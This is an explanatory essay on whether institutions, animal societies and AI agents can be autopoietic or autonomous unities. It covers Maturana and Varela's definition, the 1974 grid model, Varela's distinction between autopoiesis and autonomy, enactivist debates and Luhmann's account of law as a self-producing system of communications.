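# Whether institutions, animal societies and groups of AI agents can be autonomous unities

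## What autopoiesis means and how a living cell meets the definition

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis (from the Greek for "self" and "making") in the early 1970s for what they took to be the defining feature of living things. On their account, a cell is a single thing, distinct from its surroundings, because it continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that encloses it. They worked the idea out for cells, and how far it extends beyond them is still disputed. One question is whether a company is the same kind of thing as a cell, since it can keep trading after all its original employees have died, much as a cell goes on living while its molecules are replaced.

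Whether a system is autopoietic depends on where its new parts come from and what keeps the whole distinct as they arrive. Replacing parts is not enough, since a river keeps its course while all its water changes, but it does not make that water. Maturana and Varela gave fixed meanings to the few terms needed to state this exactly.

### Organisation and structure

A unity is anything that an observer can tell apart from its background as one thing. Most unities of interest have components, which are parts whose relations with one another make up the system. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) distinguishes such a system's organisation from its structure. The organisation is the set of relations that must hold among the parts for the thing to remain the kind of thing it is. The structure is the actual parts and relations that realise the organisation at a given time, and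 these may change while the organisation stays the same. *Introductory Tutorial* (Whitaker, 1996) repeats their example of a toilet cistern. One device detects the water level and another stops the inflow, and the relation between the two is the organisation. The plastic float and the metal valve belong to the structure, so someone could replace the plastic with wood and still have a cistern.

The components can therefore be made of any material, as long as their properties allow the required relations between them. This is why people could be tempted to apply a theory about cells to things that are not made of molecules.

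The remaining term is production, a process that makes or transforms a component. An enzyme produces something when it joins two small molecules into a third, whereas a magnet that pulls iron filings into a line only rearranges them.

Maturana came to this vocabulary while teaching medical students in Santiago, who kept asking what living systems had acquired at their origin and had kept ever since. He could only offer lists of properties, such as growth, reproduction, heredity and irritability, and he could not tell whether a list was complete without already knowing what a living system was. The problem is general. Beer's *A Factory that Makes Itself* sorts the usual scientific answers to "what is life?" into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristic behaviour. Maturana and Varela wanted to define living systems by their organisation instead. They deliberately left reproduction out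 of the definition because a unity must exist before it can reproduce, and because sterile animals such as mules are still alive.

### The definition, clause by clause

Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. Through their interactions, these components continuously regenerate the network that produced them. They also make the machine a concrete unity in the space where they exist, "by specifying the topological domain of its realization as such a network". Maturana and Varela chose the word "machine" to make clear that relations among parts explain the system, without any vital force, and the word does not imply metal or a designer.

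In a cell, the network consists of chemical reactions. Production here includes transformation and destruction, so the network includes both building new proteins and breaking down worn-out ones.

Clause (i) describes a circular process. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up particular reactions, drive the chemistry that supplies amino acids and energy. The cell uses these to build more proteins, including new copies of the same enzymes. Since enzymes degrade, the cell must keep replacing them. If a poison stops the cell from making proteins, the reactions that make everything else gradually slow down too.

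Clause (ii) adds that the system occupies a "topological domain", a region of the space in which its components exist. In the cell, the membrane encloses this region. Metabolism makes the membrane's lipid molecules, and the membrane holds enzymes and raw materials close enough together to react. If the membrane tears beyond repair, the contents disperse and metabolism stops, including the production of lipids. *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) gives this mutual dependence as the necessary feature of such a system, in which a process produces a boundary and the boundary creates the conditions the process requires.

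Chemists know of sets of molecules that catalyse one another's formation, so that the set as a whole makes more of itself. In a test tube, such a set may satisfy clause (i), but it fails clause (ii) because the glass holds it together and the reactions did not make the glass. In *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, McMullin (2000) therefore described autopoiesis, at least roughly, as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", and added that the reaction network must itself produce whatever confines it.

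A cell takes in nutrients and expels waste. Only its network of production processes is closed, in the sense that those processes lead back to one another. The particular reactions may also change. An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation steady, much as a thermostat keeps a temperature steady, and it can alter almost anything else about itself in doing so. If that organisation fails, the system disintegrates.

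Maturana and Varela contrasted autopoietic systems with allopoietic ones, whose operation produces something other than themselves. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* gives the example of a car, whose parts were made by other processes elsewhere. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) gives the example of a car factory, which produces cars. A system can help make its own parts and still be allopoietic. Varela and colleagues used the example of the ribosome, the particle in a cell that assembles proteins. A ribosome consists partly of proteins that ribosomes assembled, but it is allopoietic because a whole set of processes other than its own operation produces it as a unity.

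An observer can always describe a cell as if it were allopoietic. A brewer, for example, can treat yeast as a device that takes in sugar and gives out alcohol. Maturana and Varela allowed that an autopoietic system can serve as a component of a larger system without its own organisation changing, but they insisted that inputs and outputs belong to the observer's description. A yeast cell sets its own boundary however the brewer describes it, whereas the observer sets the boundary of an allopoietic machine by deciding where its inputs and outputs are.

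### The 1974 computer model

To show the organisation at work in something simpler than a cell, Varela, Maturana and Uribe built a small artificial chemistry on a grid. Three sorts of particle move about in it at random: many substrate particles (S), one or a few catalysts (K), and links (L), of which there are none at the start. In the notation of Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, the rules are:

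- Production: K + 2S → K + L. When two adjacent substrate particles lie next to a catalyst, they become one link.
- Disintegration: L → 2S. Any link, free or bonded, may decay back into substrate.
- Bonding: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. A chain of n links picks up another and grows by one.

At each time step the program moves the substrate, then the free links, then the catalysts. It then lets each catalyst make at most one link, and then gives every link the same small chance of decaying. After a link moves or forms, it bonds with suitable neighbours, but never at an angle of less than ninety degrees, and once bonded it no longer moves.

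Battle follows one run of a program based on this algorithm. The first link appears at step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. By step 8 the chain has almost surrounded the catalyst, but two neighbouring links sit at too sharp an angle to bond. The chain closes at step 16, when one link has decayed and the others can re-bond into a ring with the catalyst inside.

From then on the ring maintains itself, because substrate can pass through a single thickness of bonded links but catalysts and free links cannot. The trapped catalyst keeps turning incoming substrate into new links, which stay inside. When a link in the ring decays, a free one drifts into the gap and bonds there. Varela and colleagues reported that no viable structure forms unless the chance of decay is below about 0.01 per step, and that a ring with any room inside needs roughly ten links. Decay also caps the size of the ring, because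 a longer chain loses links faster while the supply of replacements stays limited.

If someone halts the program with the ring intact, the picture on the grid does not change, but Varela and colleagues would no longer call the ring autopoietic, because its organisation lay in processes that have now stopped. The ring has become a fixed arrangement in space, which they compared to a crystal.

Battle also measured how the boundary affects the chemistry inside it, using a version in which particles collide in continuous space instead of hopping between squares. Starting from 500 substrate particles and sampling every second for half an hour, he found a mean of 12.46 links with the full rules and 17.56 without the bonding rule. He interpreted this as the boundary restricting the flow of substrate to the catalyst. In a companion set of equations, the number of links settled at about 6.6 with a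 boundary, whatever the initial amount of substrate, and at about 16 without one, varying with the starting conditions. Battle wrote the boundary into the equations by hand, so they address how a boundary would steady production, not whether one would form.

The published rules of the 1974 model omitted an interaction without which the autopoietic behaviour does not appear. McMullin and Varela (1997) discovered the omission more than twenty years later, when they rebuilt the model. They called the missing interaction chain-based bond inhibition, which prevents free links next to an existing chain from bonding with one another. Bonded links cannot move, so without this rule the links inside the ring can bond together and clog the interior, leaving none free to drift into a gap. McMullin (1997), in *Computational Autopoiesis*, traced the rule to unpublished FORTRAN code associated with the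 original model. The rebuilt model does show a self-repairing ring, so the demonstration still holds, but it depends on a rule that readers had not known about and on particles with rather specialised properties.

There is also a philosophical dispute over what the model demonstrates. Varela and colleagues held that the ring satisfies the autopoietic organisation within its own two-dimensional universe, and that any space can replace physical space if the entities in it have the right properties. They reserved the word "living" for autopoietic systems in physical space. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues instead that no purely computational process can instantiate self-producing organisation, because an observer has to assign the computation to the physical events. If that is right, the ring only represents autopoiesis, just as a simulated storm only represents rain. The definition alone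 does not settle the dispute, because it mentions "the space in which the components exist" without specifying which spaces qualify.

### The six-point test

The 1974 paper ends with a key for deciding whether a given unity is autopoietic. Whitaker (2001), in *Autopoiesis Checklist*, considers it the most concise statement of the criteria in the core literature, though he warns that concise does not mean clear. Put as questions, with a "no" at any point ending the inquiry, it runs as follows:

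1. Can an observer, by interacting with the unity, identify its boundaries?
2. Does it have components that the observer can describe?
3. Is it a mechanistic system, meaning that the properties of the components give rise to relations that determine how those components interact and change?
4. Do the components of the boundary form it through their own preferences for certain neighbours and their interactions with one another?
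5. Do the interactions of the unity's components produce the components of the boundary, either by transforming earlier components or by transforming or coupling elements that enter from outside?
6. Do those interactions produce all the other components too, and does any component they do not produce play a necessary and permanent part in producing others?

A cell meets the definition, though the sixth point is harder to satisfy than the others. Its membrane is easy to identify, its components are molecules, and their chemical properties determine how they react. Lipids form the membrane because their water-repelling tails cluster together, which meets the fourth point, and the cell makes most of those lipids itself from material it takes in. The sixth point is harder because cells do not make their magnesium or potassium, and human cells have to import several amino acids ready-made. These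 substances help produce other components, so the second half of the point covers them if "permanent" is read loosely enough to include ions that continually enter and leave the cell.

A salt crystal has a surface and parts, but it fails the third point if one follows the paper's distinction, under which a crystal's organisation consists of spatial relations and a mechanistic system's consists of relations between processes. Someone might object that a growing crystal is a process. It would then pass the fourth point, since its ions hold their places by attracting their neighbours, but it would fail the fifth because it collects ions from the solution and makes none.

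A candle flame is a harder case because it has a visible edge, its gases turn over constantly, and it helps to keep itself going by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. It fails at the fourth point because its edge is the zone where fuel vapour meets oxygen, and no components there join to form an enclosure. According to Protevi's outline of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela applied to such cases the general principle that autocatalytic processes are not autopoietic because they do not determine their own topology. McMullin suggested, more tentatively, that a self-made boundary should be able to keep two identically organised networks apart. Two bacteria pressed together ordinarily remain separate, whereas two candle flames brought together merge into one.

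A car factory has walls, machines and a clear order of operations. Whether its walls meet the fourth point is arguable, but it clearly fails the fifth, because builders put up the walls and toolmakers supplied the presses. A factory that built other factories would still fail, because it would be producing something other than itself, however similar. To pass, it would have to use its own presses and walls to keep remaking those presses and walls as they wore out.

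The sixth point also applies to the 1974 model. No reaction in that model produces the catalyst, which qualifies only because it is a permanent and necessary part of producing the links. In *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*, von Kamp (2002) concluded that the entities in the original model are not autopoietic, but that those in his extended version, which also reproduce, are. He blamed much of the difficulty on ambiguities in the theory. That seems fair, because if experts can disagree about a ring of ten links on a grid, the test will not automatically settle whether an institution is autopoietic.

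### Two senses of "autonomy"

Maturana and Varela called autopoietic systems autonomous, meaning that every change in such a system is subordinate to maintaining its own organisation. The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a glossary of the theory, records that Varela took "autonomy" literally, as "self-law", and opposed it to control from outside. He later widened the term to cover any system with organisational closure, which made autopoiesis one kind of autonomy among others. Such a system is a network of processes that depend on one another to continue and together mark the network off as a unity, whether or not they produce components.

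Engineers use "autonomous" differently, to describe a vehicle or piece of software that does its job without a person at the controls. Researchers in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems, have mixed up the two senses. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no agreement in the field on what the term means.

People call AI agents autonomous in the engineer's sense. An AI agent is a running instance of a model that pursues a task by taking actions, often through tools and messages, and a capable one may work for many hours without help. Its work produces code, text or a booking. Training runs produced the model, chip plants produced the processors, and an operator keeps them running. By the standard of the car factory, such an agent is allopoietic. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* describes most traditional computing the same way.

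A system can also be autonomous in Varela's sense without being independent in the engineer's sense. A tapeworm depends on its host for food and warmth, so an engineer would not call it independent. It is still autonomous in Varela's sense, because the processes that make up the worm keep remaking it.

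## Varela's view that collectives can be autonomous but not autopoietic

A tapeworm is both autonomous and autopoietic. Varela argued that a firm or a conversation could be autonomous without being autopoietic, because its processes might sustain one another and mark it off as one thing without producing its parts. He developed this wider notion of autonomy in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) and applied it to collectives there and in two papers of 1981. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson have since re-edited the book with new essays and marginal notes.

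Varela's and Maturana's views on this question had diverged. According to Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer #10*, Maturana spent the 1970s treating autopoiesis as something that might also occur outside organisms, while Varela looked for a formal account of a broader class of systems.

### The claim Varela was answering

Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist who had tried to apply his field to running Chile's economy, went further than Maturana and Varela in his preface to their joint book. He claimed that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, including firms, universities, hospitals, departments of state and whole countries. He argued that an institution survives, that its way of surviving meets the criteria for autopoiesis, and that it may change its entire appearance and apparent purpose in the process. He accepted that institutions would then have to count as alive, though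 he admitted that this sounded odd.

Stafford Beer argued that someone who tries to reform his own life will find it hard because his family is itself autopoietic and keeps treating him as the man he was. In Beer's view, a country that attempts socialism meets the same resistance from the international capitalism around it.

Stafford Beer said that he had checked the claim against the book's criteria at every point, but his preface does not show the steps. It describes an institution that keeps its organisation while its structure changes. A cistern also keeps its organisation when someone replaces its plastic float with a wooden one. Keeping the same organisation therefore does not show that a system produces its own parts, which the definition of autopoiesis requires.

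By 1981 Varela was calling it a category mistake to apply autopoiesis to collectives. According to Whitaker, he was criticizing Stafford Beer and a 1976 paper by Zeleny and Pierre. Luhmann's view that social systems produce themselves out of communications came later.

### The two arguments

Varela had two reasons for denying that collectives are autopoietic. One concerns boundaries:

1. An autopoietic system has a topological boundary, which it acquires by producing its own components.
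2. Animal societies and human institutions have no such boundary.
3. Therefore animal societies and human institutions are not autopoietic.

The other concerns production:

1. What defines an autopoietic system as a unity is a set of relations of production among its components.
2. What defines a firm or a conversation as a unity is a set of other relations, such as instructions and linguistic agreement.
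3. Therefore firms and conversations are not autopoietic.

Both arguments are valid, and either would be enough if its premises were true, because autopoiesis by definition requires both a network of production and a self-specified domain. Varela stated the production argument with some caution. *Autopoietic Theory and Social Systems*, a tutorial on the Chinese website 公法评论, quotes him as writing that the relations in a firm or a conversation are "better captured by operations other than productions". He also called it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as producing components. Those phrases support the claim that autopoiesis describes firms poorly, which is weaker than the claim that no firm could ever be autopoietic.

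The two arguments are only partly independent. Whitaker's summary presents the absence of production in societies as a result of their lack of a topological boundary. But a missing boundary does not show that production is missing, since a set of molecules that catalyse one another's formation in a test tube produces its components without enclosing itself. The reverse inference works better, because a collective that produced nothing could not have produced a boundary, although it might sit inside walls that somebody else had built.

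A medieval town whose citizens built and repaired their own wall shows how Varela's boundary argument differs from his production argument. The boundary argument would be hard to make, because the town's own members produced its enclosure, so Varela would have to rely on the production argument. He could reply that charters, offices and obligations made the place a town, since many towns had no wall, and that the masons' work was therefore not part of the relations that defined it.

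The production argument also depends on what counts as a component. A firm does not make its employees, but Maturana and Varela had written that coupled living things could form an autopoietic system even if the components it produced were not those living things. To exclude a firm completely, Varela would therefore need to show that it does not produce itself out of anything else either, such as its offices, decisions or messages. In the remarks that survive in the tutorial, he names the relations he thought more apt but does not go through these alternatives one by one.

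### How an observer can mistake a group for one living thing

Varela thought that a system made of living parts could itself be autopoietic. The joint book treats a multicellular organism as a second-order autopoietic unity, in which autopoietic cells couple to form a larger system that is also autopoietic. The cells then maintain themselves in ways that are subordinate to maintaining the whole.

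The mistake arises when living things are coupled in some other way. An observer may see such a group as autopoietic because the group exists only as long as its members keep themselves alive. But if relations other than production define the group, the book says, "it is not an autopoietic system and the observer is mistaken". The group's apparent autopoiesis is incidental to that of its members. Whitaker quotes the passage from Varela's 1979 book as a rebuttal of social autopoiesis, but it also appears in the joint book, so Maturana had put his name to it too.

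A chess club that has met every week for forty years looks from outside like a single thing that endures while its material turns over, as a cell does. Its members have replaced most of the molecules in their bodies many times, and the membership has changed too. But the members' own metabolisms replaced those molecules, and the club recruited its new members rather than producing them. It is a club because of its fixtures, its rules and the members' agreement to turn up.

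Varela also thought the confusion arose because scientists know living systems in more detail than any other autonomous systems, so the basis of autonomy is easiest to see in living systems. People who recognise autonomy in an institution may then call it autopoietic, using the word that fits living systems.

### What organisational closure keeps and what it drops

The *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* reproduces Varela's 1979 definitions of both kinds of system. Set side by side, they show how much he took out:

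| | Autopoietic system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| What the network consists of | Processes that produce components | Processes, of no specified kind |
| How it keeps going | The components interact and so regenerate the network that produced them | The processes depend on one another, recursively, for their generation and realisation |
| How it becomes one thing | The components make it a concrete unity in the space where they exist, by specifying its topological domain | The processes make it a unity "recognizable in the space (domain) in which the processes exist" |

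Varela's definition of autonomy omits the production of components and the word "topological", both of which appear in the definition of autopoiesis. It keeps the requirements that the processes sustain one another and that they make the system a unity, which together make up organisational closure. Every autopoietic system is autonomous, because producing one another's components is one way in which processes can sustain one another, but not every autonomous system is autopoietic.

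Many collectives would fail even this weaker test. In a 1978 paper, Varela and Joseph Goguen contrasted the circular network of a closed system with a tree of hierarchical processes. A firm that worked like its organisation chart, with orders passing down and nothing coming back, would be a tree. Real firms usually do better on the test because sales figures and complaints travel up and alter the next round of orders.

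The system must also mark its own boundary. Trades in the European wheat market depend on one another, but they also depend on trades in Chicago and on the price of maize. If the market stops at Europe only because an economist chose to draw the line there, its own processes have not marked it off, and it is not an autonomous system. This requirement is easy to overlook because Varela is best known in this debate for denying that societies have a topological boundary, or enclosure. He still required the system's own processes to create some difference between inside and outside.

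This demand is somewhat indefinite because the word "recognizable" leaves open who has to recognise the unity. Varela wrote elsewhere in the 1979 book that anyone who establishes a system's boundaries does so from a cognitive point of view, which includes some notion of value or interest. The two statements are compatible if the processes must constitute the unity and an observer needs a certain point of view to notice it. If the point of view were enough, an observer could turn any collection into an autonomous system by taking an interest in it.

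In 1981 Varela reworded the definition and restored some of what he had removed. He defined an autonomous system as a network of interactions among components that regenerate the network "that produced them" and that specify the unity's boundaries "as a cleavage from the background". Whitaker remarks that this practically restates the definition of autopoiesis. If "produced" has its full meaning, a firm that is not autopoietic because it produces no components is not autonomous for the same reason, and Varela's distinction disappears. The 1979 wording avoids this problem, as does Varela's later description of closure as a circular process "whose primary effect is its own production" (1997). Such a process renews itself, and may do so without making any components.

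### A conversation and a family

Suppose two friends are planning a holiday. The processes are their questions, answers, objections and nods. Each answer gives the other person something to respond to, and if one friend stops responding, the other processes stop too. A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't depend on responses in this way, because it continues whether or not anyone listens.

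The conversation also distinguishes itself from its surroundings. When the waiter asks about the bill, the friends treat his question as an interruption. Then one of them asks "where were we?" and they return to the ferry timetable. The friends' own conduct determines which remarks belong to the conversation, and an eavesdropper could learn this by observing them. Varela allowed that observers inside an autonomous system can help specify it, and the friend who asks "where were we?" is doing so.

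This conversation has no physical boundary separating it from the one at the next table, since the sounds of both fill the same room, and it did not produce the two friends. On Varela's account, its remarks are related by linguistic agreement, in which an earlier remark gives a speaker a reason to reply and she makes the reply herself. So the conversation meets the 1979 definition of autonomy but is not autopoietic, unless one stretches "production" to include prompting someone else to produce something.

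A family is harder to classify. During the early 1980s some family therapists described families as autopoietic, and Whitaker reports that Varela objected in 1989 that they had confused autopoiesis with the more general idea of autonomy. But parents do produce children, who are components of the family if its members are. Varela could answer that the mother's body produces the child, and that birth is only one way of joining a family, since people also join through adoption and marriage. Care, authority and a shared sense of who belongs hold the family together through these changes. This answer is reasonable, but Varela would have to concede that some collectives produce some of their members. Whether a family is autopoietic would then depend on whether this production belongs to its organisation.

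Varela's denial that collectives are autopoietic is clearer than his belief that they are autonomous. The tutorial on 公法评论 concludes that he left the matter open, but it also quotes him as saying that units like a firm or a conversation "are autonomous", with a closure made of instructions and agreements. He said this plainly about the two examples, but he did not build a general theory of society on it.

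### The enactive extension

Varela's weaker notion became central to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science he helped found, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. Thompson (2007), in *Mind in Life*, contrasts autonomous systems, such as a cell, an animal or an ant colony, with a bank machine, whose designers determine from outside what counts as a correct output. We call a wrong output from the machine an error, but an unsatisfactory interaction with an autonomous system is more like a misunderstanding in a conversation.

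Besides the two conditions in the table, Thompson's definition requires the processes to determine which interactions the system can have with its environment. He takes autopoiesis to be the best-understood case of autonomy, and for him it requires a material boundary that the system makes. Other autonomous systems don't need one. The nervous system, on his account, is closed because what an animal senses and how it moves depend on each other. He says the members of an insect colony also form an autonomous network, with a boundary that is "social and territorial, not material".

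This answers the boundary argument as far as autonomy is concerned, since a colony can have a boundary without having a skin. But Thompson mentions the colony only in passing and does not describe the processes that maintain its social and territorial limits. His example shows what a non-material boundary could be, but entomologists would have to find out whether colonies have one.

In 2007 Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo applied the idea to brief encounters between two people, proposing that the encounter itself can become an autonomous process. Their best-known illustration is of two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and for a moment they cannot get past. Neither wants this to continue, but each sidestep, though meant to end the encounter, provokes a matching one and prolongs it.

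On their account, an encounter counts as a social interaction only if the people's mutual adjustments form a pattern that sustains itself for a while and both people remain autonomous throughout. If one of them picks the other up and carries him down the corridor, the encounter no longer qualifies, because only one person is still regulating what happens between them. The requirement that both remain autonomous fits Varela's example of a conversation better than it fits a multicellular organism, whose cells are subordinate to the whole. An encounter can therefore have an organisation of its own without the people in it losing their autonomy.

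The corridor example also shows how little may be needed to meet the weaker notion. The sidestepping sustains itself for perhaps three seconds, and it may not mark itself off from the rest of the two people's movements. An observer may just pick it out because it is funny. De Jaegher and Di Paolo would point out that the participants feel it too, since each notices that he has lost control of the encounter. That is evidence of a pattern that neither person intended, but it is weaker evidence of a unity, since two people who push a swing door from opposite sides also frustrate each other without forming one.

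### Villalobos and Ward's objection

The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object to a different step in the enactive argument. Enactive writers say that an autonomous system is a self, with a perspective from which things in its environment are good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium lives. Villalobos and Ward, who defend Maturana's more austere version of the theory, accept that living systems are organisationally closed but deny that having a perspective follows from this closure.

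They begin by separating two meanings of "autonomous" in Thompson's book. It can mean that a system determines its own behaviour, or that its processes form a closed circle. They argue that self-determination is too common to be of interest. Pushing the button on a tape recorder, for example, only triggers what happens next, and the recorder's own structure determines what that is. Maturana thought this was true of every physical system, living or not.

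Closure distinguishes some systems from others, but Villalobos and Ward argue that it cannot give a system a direction. If an animal's sensing and moving depend on each other, they form a loop that runs through the environment as well as the body. This loop has no beginning or end and does not point at anything. An observer can say that the animal is directed towards its surroundings, but nothing in the loop singles out the part that runs through the environment.

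Their main counterexample is a burning candle, whose flame vaporises the wax that feeds it. The process is circular and selective, since the flame depends on oxygen but not on argon. Yet nobody concludes that the candle seeks oxygen or that oxygen matters to it. The candle is not autopoietic because it has no enclosure, but autonomy does not require one, so it is much harder to say why the candle should not qualify as autonomous.

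An enactivist can answer part of this by insisting on the whole definition, which requires the processes of an autonomous system both to sustain one another and to constitute it as a unity. A bacterium's metabolism and membrane maintain each other, but the bacterium does nothing to replenish the sugar around it. The sugar therefore lies outside the closed network, even though the bacterium's sensing and moving run through it. This restores the difference between inside and outside that the circle seemed to erase. It does not yet give the bacterium a perspective, and the same difference may hold for the candle, whose flame draws in fresh air as the hot gases rise but does nothing to replenish the oxygen in the room.

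The fuller reply draws on Di Paolo's 2005 argument that closure must be supplemented by adaptivity, a system's capacity to register that it is nearing the limits within which it can survive and to change what it does accordingly. A bacterium swimming into poorer water tumbles and heads another way, whereas a candle running out of oxygen only burns lower. Adaptivity supplies the missing direction because the system acts to move away from its own breakdown. The reply also concedes the central point to Villalobos and Ward, who had argued only that closure was not enough and had left open whether something else might justify talk of purposes.

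Given this concession, showing that a firm or a conversation is organisationally closed would not show that anything is good or bad for it. One would also have to show that it regulates itself, and Varela's warning about observers applies here too. When a conversation is about to break down into a quarrel, somebody usually changes the subject. This looks like the conversation regulating itself, but it may only be one participant avoiding a quarrel for their own reasons.

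## Luhmann's view that social systems produce themselves out of communications

Varela thought that a conversation keeps itself going without producing its components. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) agreed with Varela that no society produces human beings, but he took the components to be communications rather than people, and he thought that a conversation does produce those. He built a general theory of society on this idea in *Soziale Systeme* (1984) and applied it to law, politics, the economy and the mass media. His theory is the most developed case for social autopoiesis, and most later writers on either side respond to it.

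### Why Luhmann put people in the environment

Sociologists had long asked how a social system can outlast its members. Poli (2010), in *The Complexity of Self-reference*, compares Luhmann's answer with two earlier ones. For Vilfredo Pareto, a society continues because its members have children. Talcott Parsons objected that having children is a biological process, so it cannot be the specifically social way a society continues. He thought a social system lasts because people keep reproducing its roles, such as judge, employee or mother. Luhmann added that roles depend on meanings, which also change. Families still have fathers, but what people expect of a father has changed a good deal within a few decades. People confirm or revise such expectations by communicating, so Luhmann concluded that a social system reproduces itself through communication.

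On this view a society contains all communications and nothing else, while human bodies and minds belong to its environment. Luhmann accepted that a society needs them, but he regarded a living body, a mind and a society as separate autopoietic systems, each making its own kind of components. Other people cannot encounter a person's thoughts, only what she says or does. Poli likewise says that social systems need a material basis but, once they have it, reproduce themselves according to their own laws.

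Whitaker reports that Bednarz defended this move by arguing that Varela's difficulty came from mixing the biological and social domains. New human beings are produced biologically, and exchanging messages does not build anyone's body, so anyone asking whether a society produces itself should look for social components. That is a good reason to look for them, but it does not show that communications produce one another.

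### How one communication makes the next possible

Luhmann defined a communication as a unity of three selections, none of which is a communication on its own. Information is what someone communicates, out of everything she might have communicated. Utterance is how and why she communicates it. Understanding is what the receiver makes of it, which may be a misunderstanding.

Suppose a tenant emails her landlord to say that the boiler has broken down again:

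1. She selects the information. She writes about the boiler and leaves out the damp.
2. She selects the utterance. She writes instead of phoning, includes the word "again" and copies in the council. If the landlord's spam filter catches the email and nobody else reads it, no communication takes place.
3. The landlord reads the email and distinguishes what she is reporting from her act of reporting it. He takes it as a threat, perhaps wrongly. The communication is now complete, and as an event it is also over, though the email survives as a trace.
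4. He accepts or rejects what he has understood. Luhmann counted this as a fourth selection, which belongs to the next communication. The landlord may take up the information and ask what is wrong with the boiler, or he may take up the utterance and ask why she involved the council. Either reply gives the tenant something to answer.

Since each communication ends as soon as it is complete, a social system lasts only as long as new ones follow. They also have to differ from the ones before, because two people who only repeat themselves soon stop talking. A protein may last for days, so a cell can survive a short pause in production more easily than a conversation can, but this is a difference of degree. Mingers (2014), in *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*, accepts events as components because a protein, viewed over a long enough period, also occurs and then is gone.

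Luhmann acknowledged that one part of the biological model does not apply to societies. A cell dies when its organisation breaks down, but feudal Europe became industrial Europe without one society dying and another beginning at any particular moment. In *System as Difference*, Luhmann (2006) therefore required only continuity for a social system to keep its identity, and did not require it to retain any particular structural element. This answers the objection that the theory cannot allow for radical change. It also makes the theory harder to test, because biologists learn what a cell's organisation consists of partly by seeing what kills it, and societies have no comparable death to study.

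### The legal system as the worked case

Luhmann thought that modern society had divided itself into subsystems, including law, politics, science and the economy, each with a different task. Law suits his theory especially well, because lawyers record how each legal communication depends on others.

Suppose the landlord does nothing and the tenant sues. The judge rules that the landlord broke his duty to keep the flat heated and must repay part of the rent. She cites a statute and an earlier appeal decision about what counts as adequate heating. The statute is law because parliament passed it by a procedure that constitutional law prescribes, and the appeal decision is law because another statute gave that court its powers. In a country that follows precedent, the new ruling becomes law for later judges. One may apply it, another may find that it does not cover his case, and a higher court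 may overrule it. All three decisions continue the network, because each is a further legal communication that refers to an earlier one.

A communication belongs to this network if it uses the code legal/illegal. The tenant's claim that the landlord is breaking the law belongs to it, even though she is not a lawyer, but a neighbour's remark that the landlord is mean does not. The rent payment belongs to the economy, whose code is paying/not paying.

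The code alone cannot determine whether a flat at fourteen degrees is legal or illegal. In *Law as a Social System*, Luhmann (2004) uses the term "programmes" for the statutes, precedents and contract terms by which people apply the code. Legislators and judges can change the programmes while the code stays the same. In Maturana and Varela's vocabulary, the code is roughly part of law's organisation and the programmes are part of its structure.

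Luhmann described law as normatively closed and cognitively open to its environment. A normative expectation, in his sense, is one that people keep when events disappoint it, and a cognitive expectation is one that they revise. If half the landlords in a city leave their boilers broken, a judge still holds that landlords must repair them. But if a heating engineer testifies that the tenant's flat was warm all winter, the judge revises her view of the case. Only legal norms, however, can make the temperature of the flat a breach. Rottleuthner's *A Purified Sociology of Law* describes such a system as communicating about its environment but never with it.

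Luhmann did not treat legislation as an exception, even though politicians make it for political reasons. He argued that a parliamentary vote creates law only because constitutional law gives it that effect. He called a lasting link between subsystems a structural coupling. A constitution couples law with politics, and the rules of property and contract couple law with the economy. Each subsystem in a coupling reacts to events in the other in its own way.

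Gunther Teubner, a German jurist, used this view to explain how law becomes autonomous. In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* he described law's autonomy as self-referential closure, reached through social and legal evolution. *Law as an Autopoietic System* (1993) develops the account using the hypercycle, a term from chemistry for a cycle made up of self-reproducing cycles. When village elders settle quarrels by custom and personal standing, nothing about the process is specifically legal. Law gains some autonomy when people begin to define legal acts, norms and procedures in legal terms, such as by adopting a rule about what counts as a valid rule. It becomes autopoietic when these components produce one another, with acts creating norms and norms governing acts.

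Teubner concluded that law can be more or less autonomous, although its circle of self-production either closes or does not. Luhmann allowed no degrees of autopoiesis, and borrowed Maturana's remark that a woman cannot be a little pregnant. The Brazilian jurist Marcelo Neves has argued that law in Brazil is in important respects allopoietic, because economic and political pressures and personal connections override the legal code. His argument suggests that whether law is autopoietic is partly an empirical question. A court system in which bribes regularly settle cases has judges, statutes and rulings, but its rulings do not depend on earlier law in the way Luhmann's theory requires.

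Teubner also applied the theory to companies. In *How the Law Thinks* he discusses the view that the social reality of a legal person lies in a collectivity's "socially binding self-description". When a manager signs a lease on a company's behalf, people writing later letters, invoices and lawsuits treat the company as the party that made the promise. The members' communications thus describe the whole network as one actor, and people attribute further communications to that actor. On this account, a firm's own communications produce its unity, even if its founders built its office and its employees come from elsewhere.

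### How this answers Varela's two arguments

By treating communications rather than people as the components of social systems, Luhmann can reply to both of Varela's arguments, about boundaries and about production. If people were the components of a legal system, its boundary would have to enclose them, and it doesn't. Communications belong to a domain of meaning, where what lies inside depends on how they refer to one another. A legal opinion that a lawyer emails from Lisbon to Oslo is inside the legal system, while a judge's remark about lunch is outside it, even if she makes it in court. The opinion is inside because it uses the code, and that use is itself part of the system's operation.

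Luhmann would reply similarly to the production argument. He would count the instructions and agreements that Varela said relate the parts of a firm as the parts themselves. An instruction leads to a report, the report to a decision and the decision to further instructions, so the network produces more components of the kind it already has.

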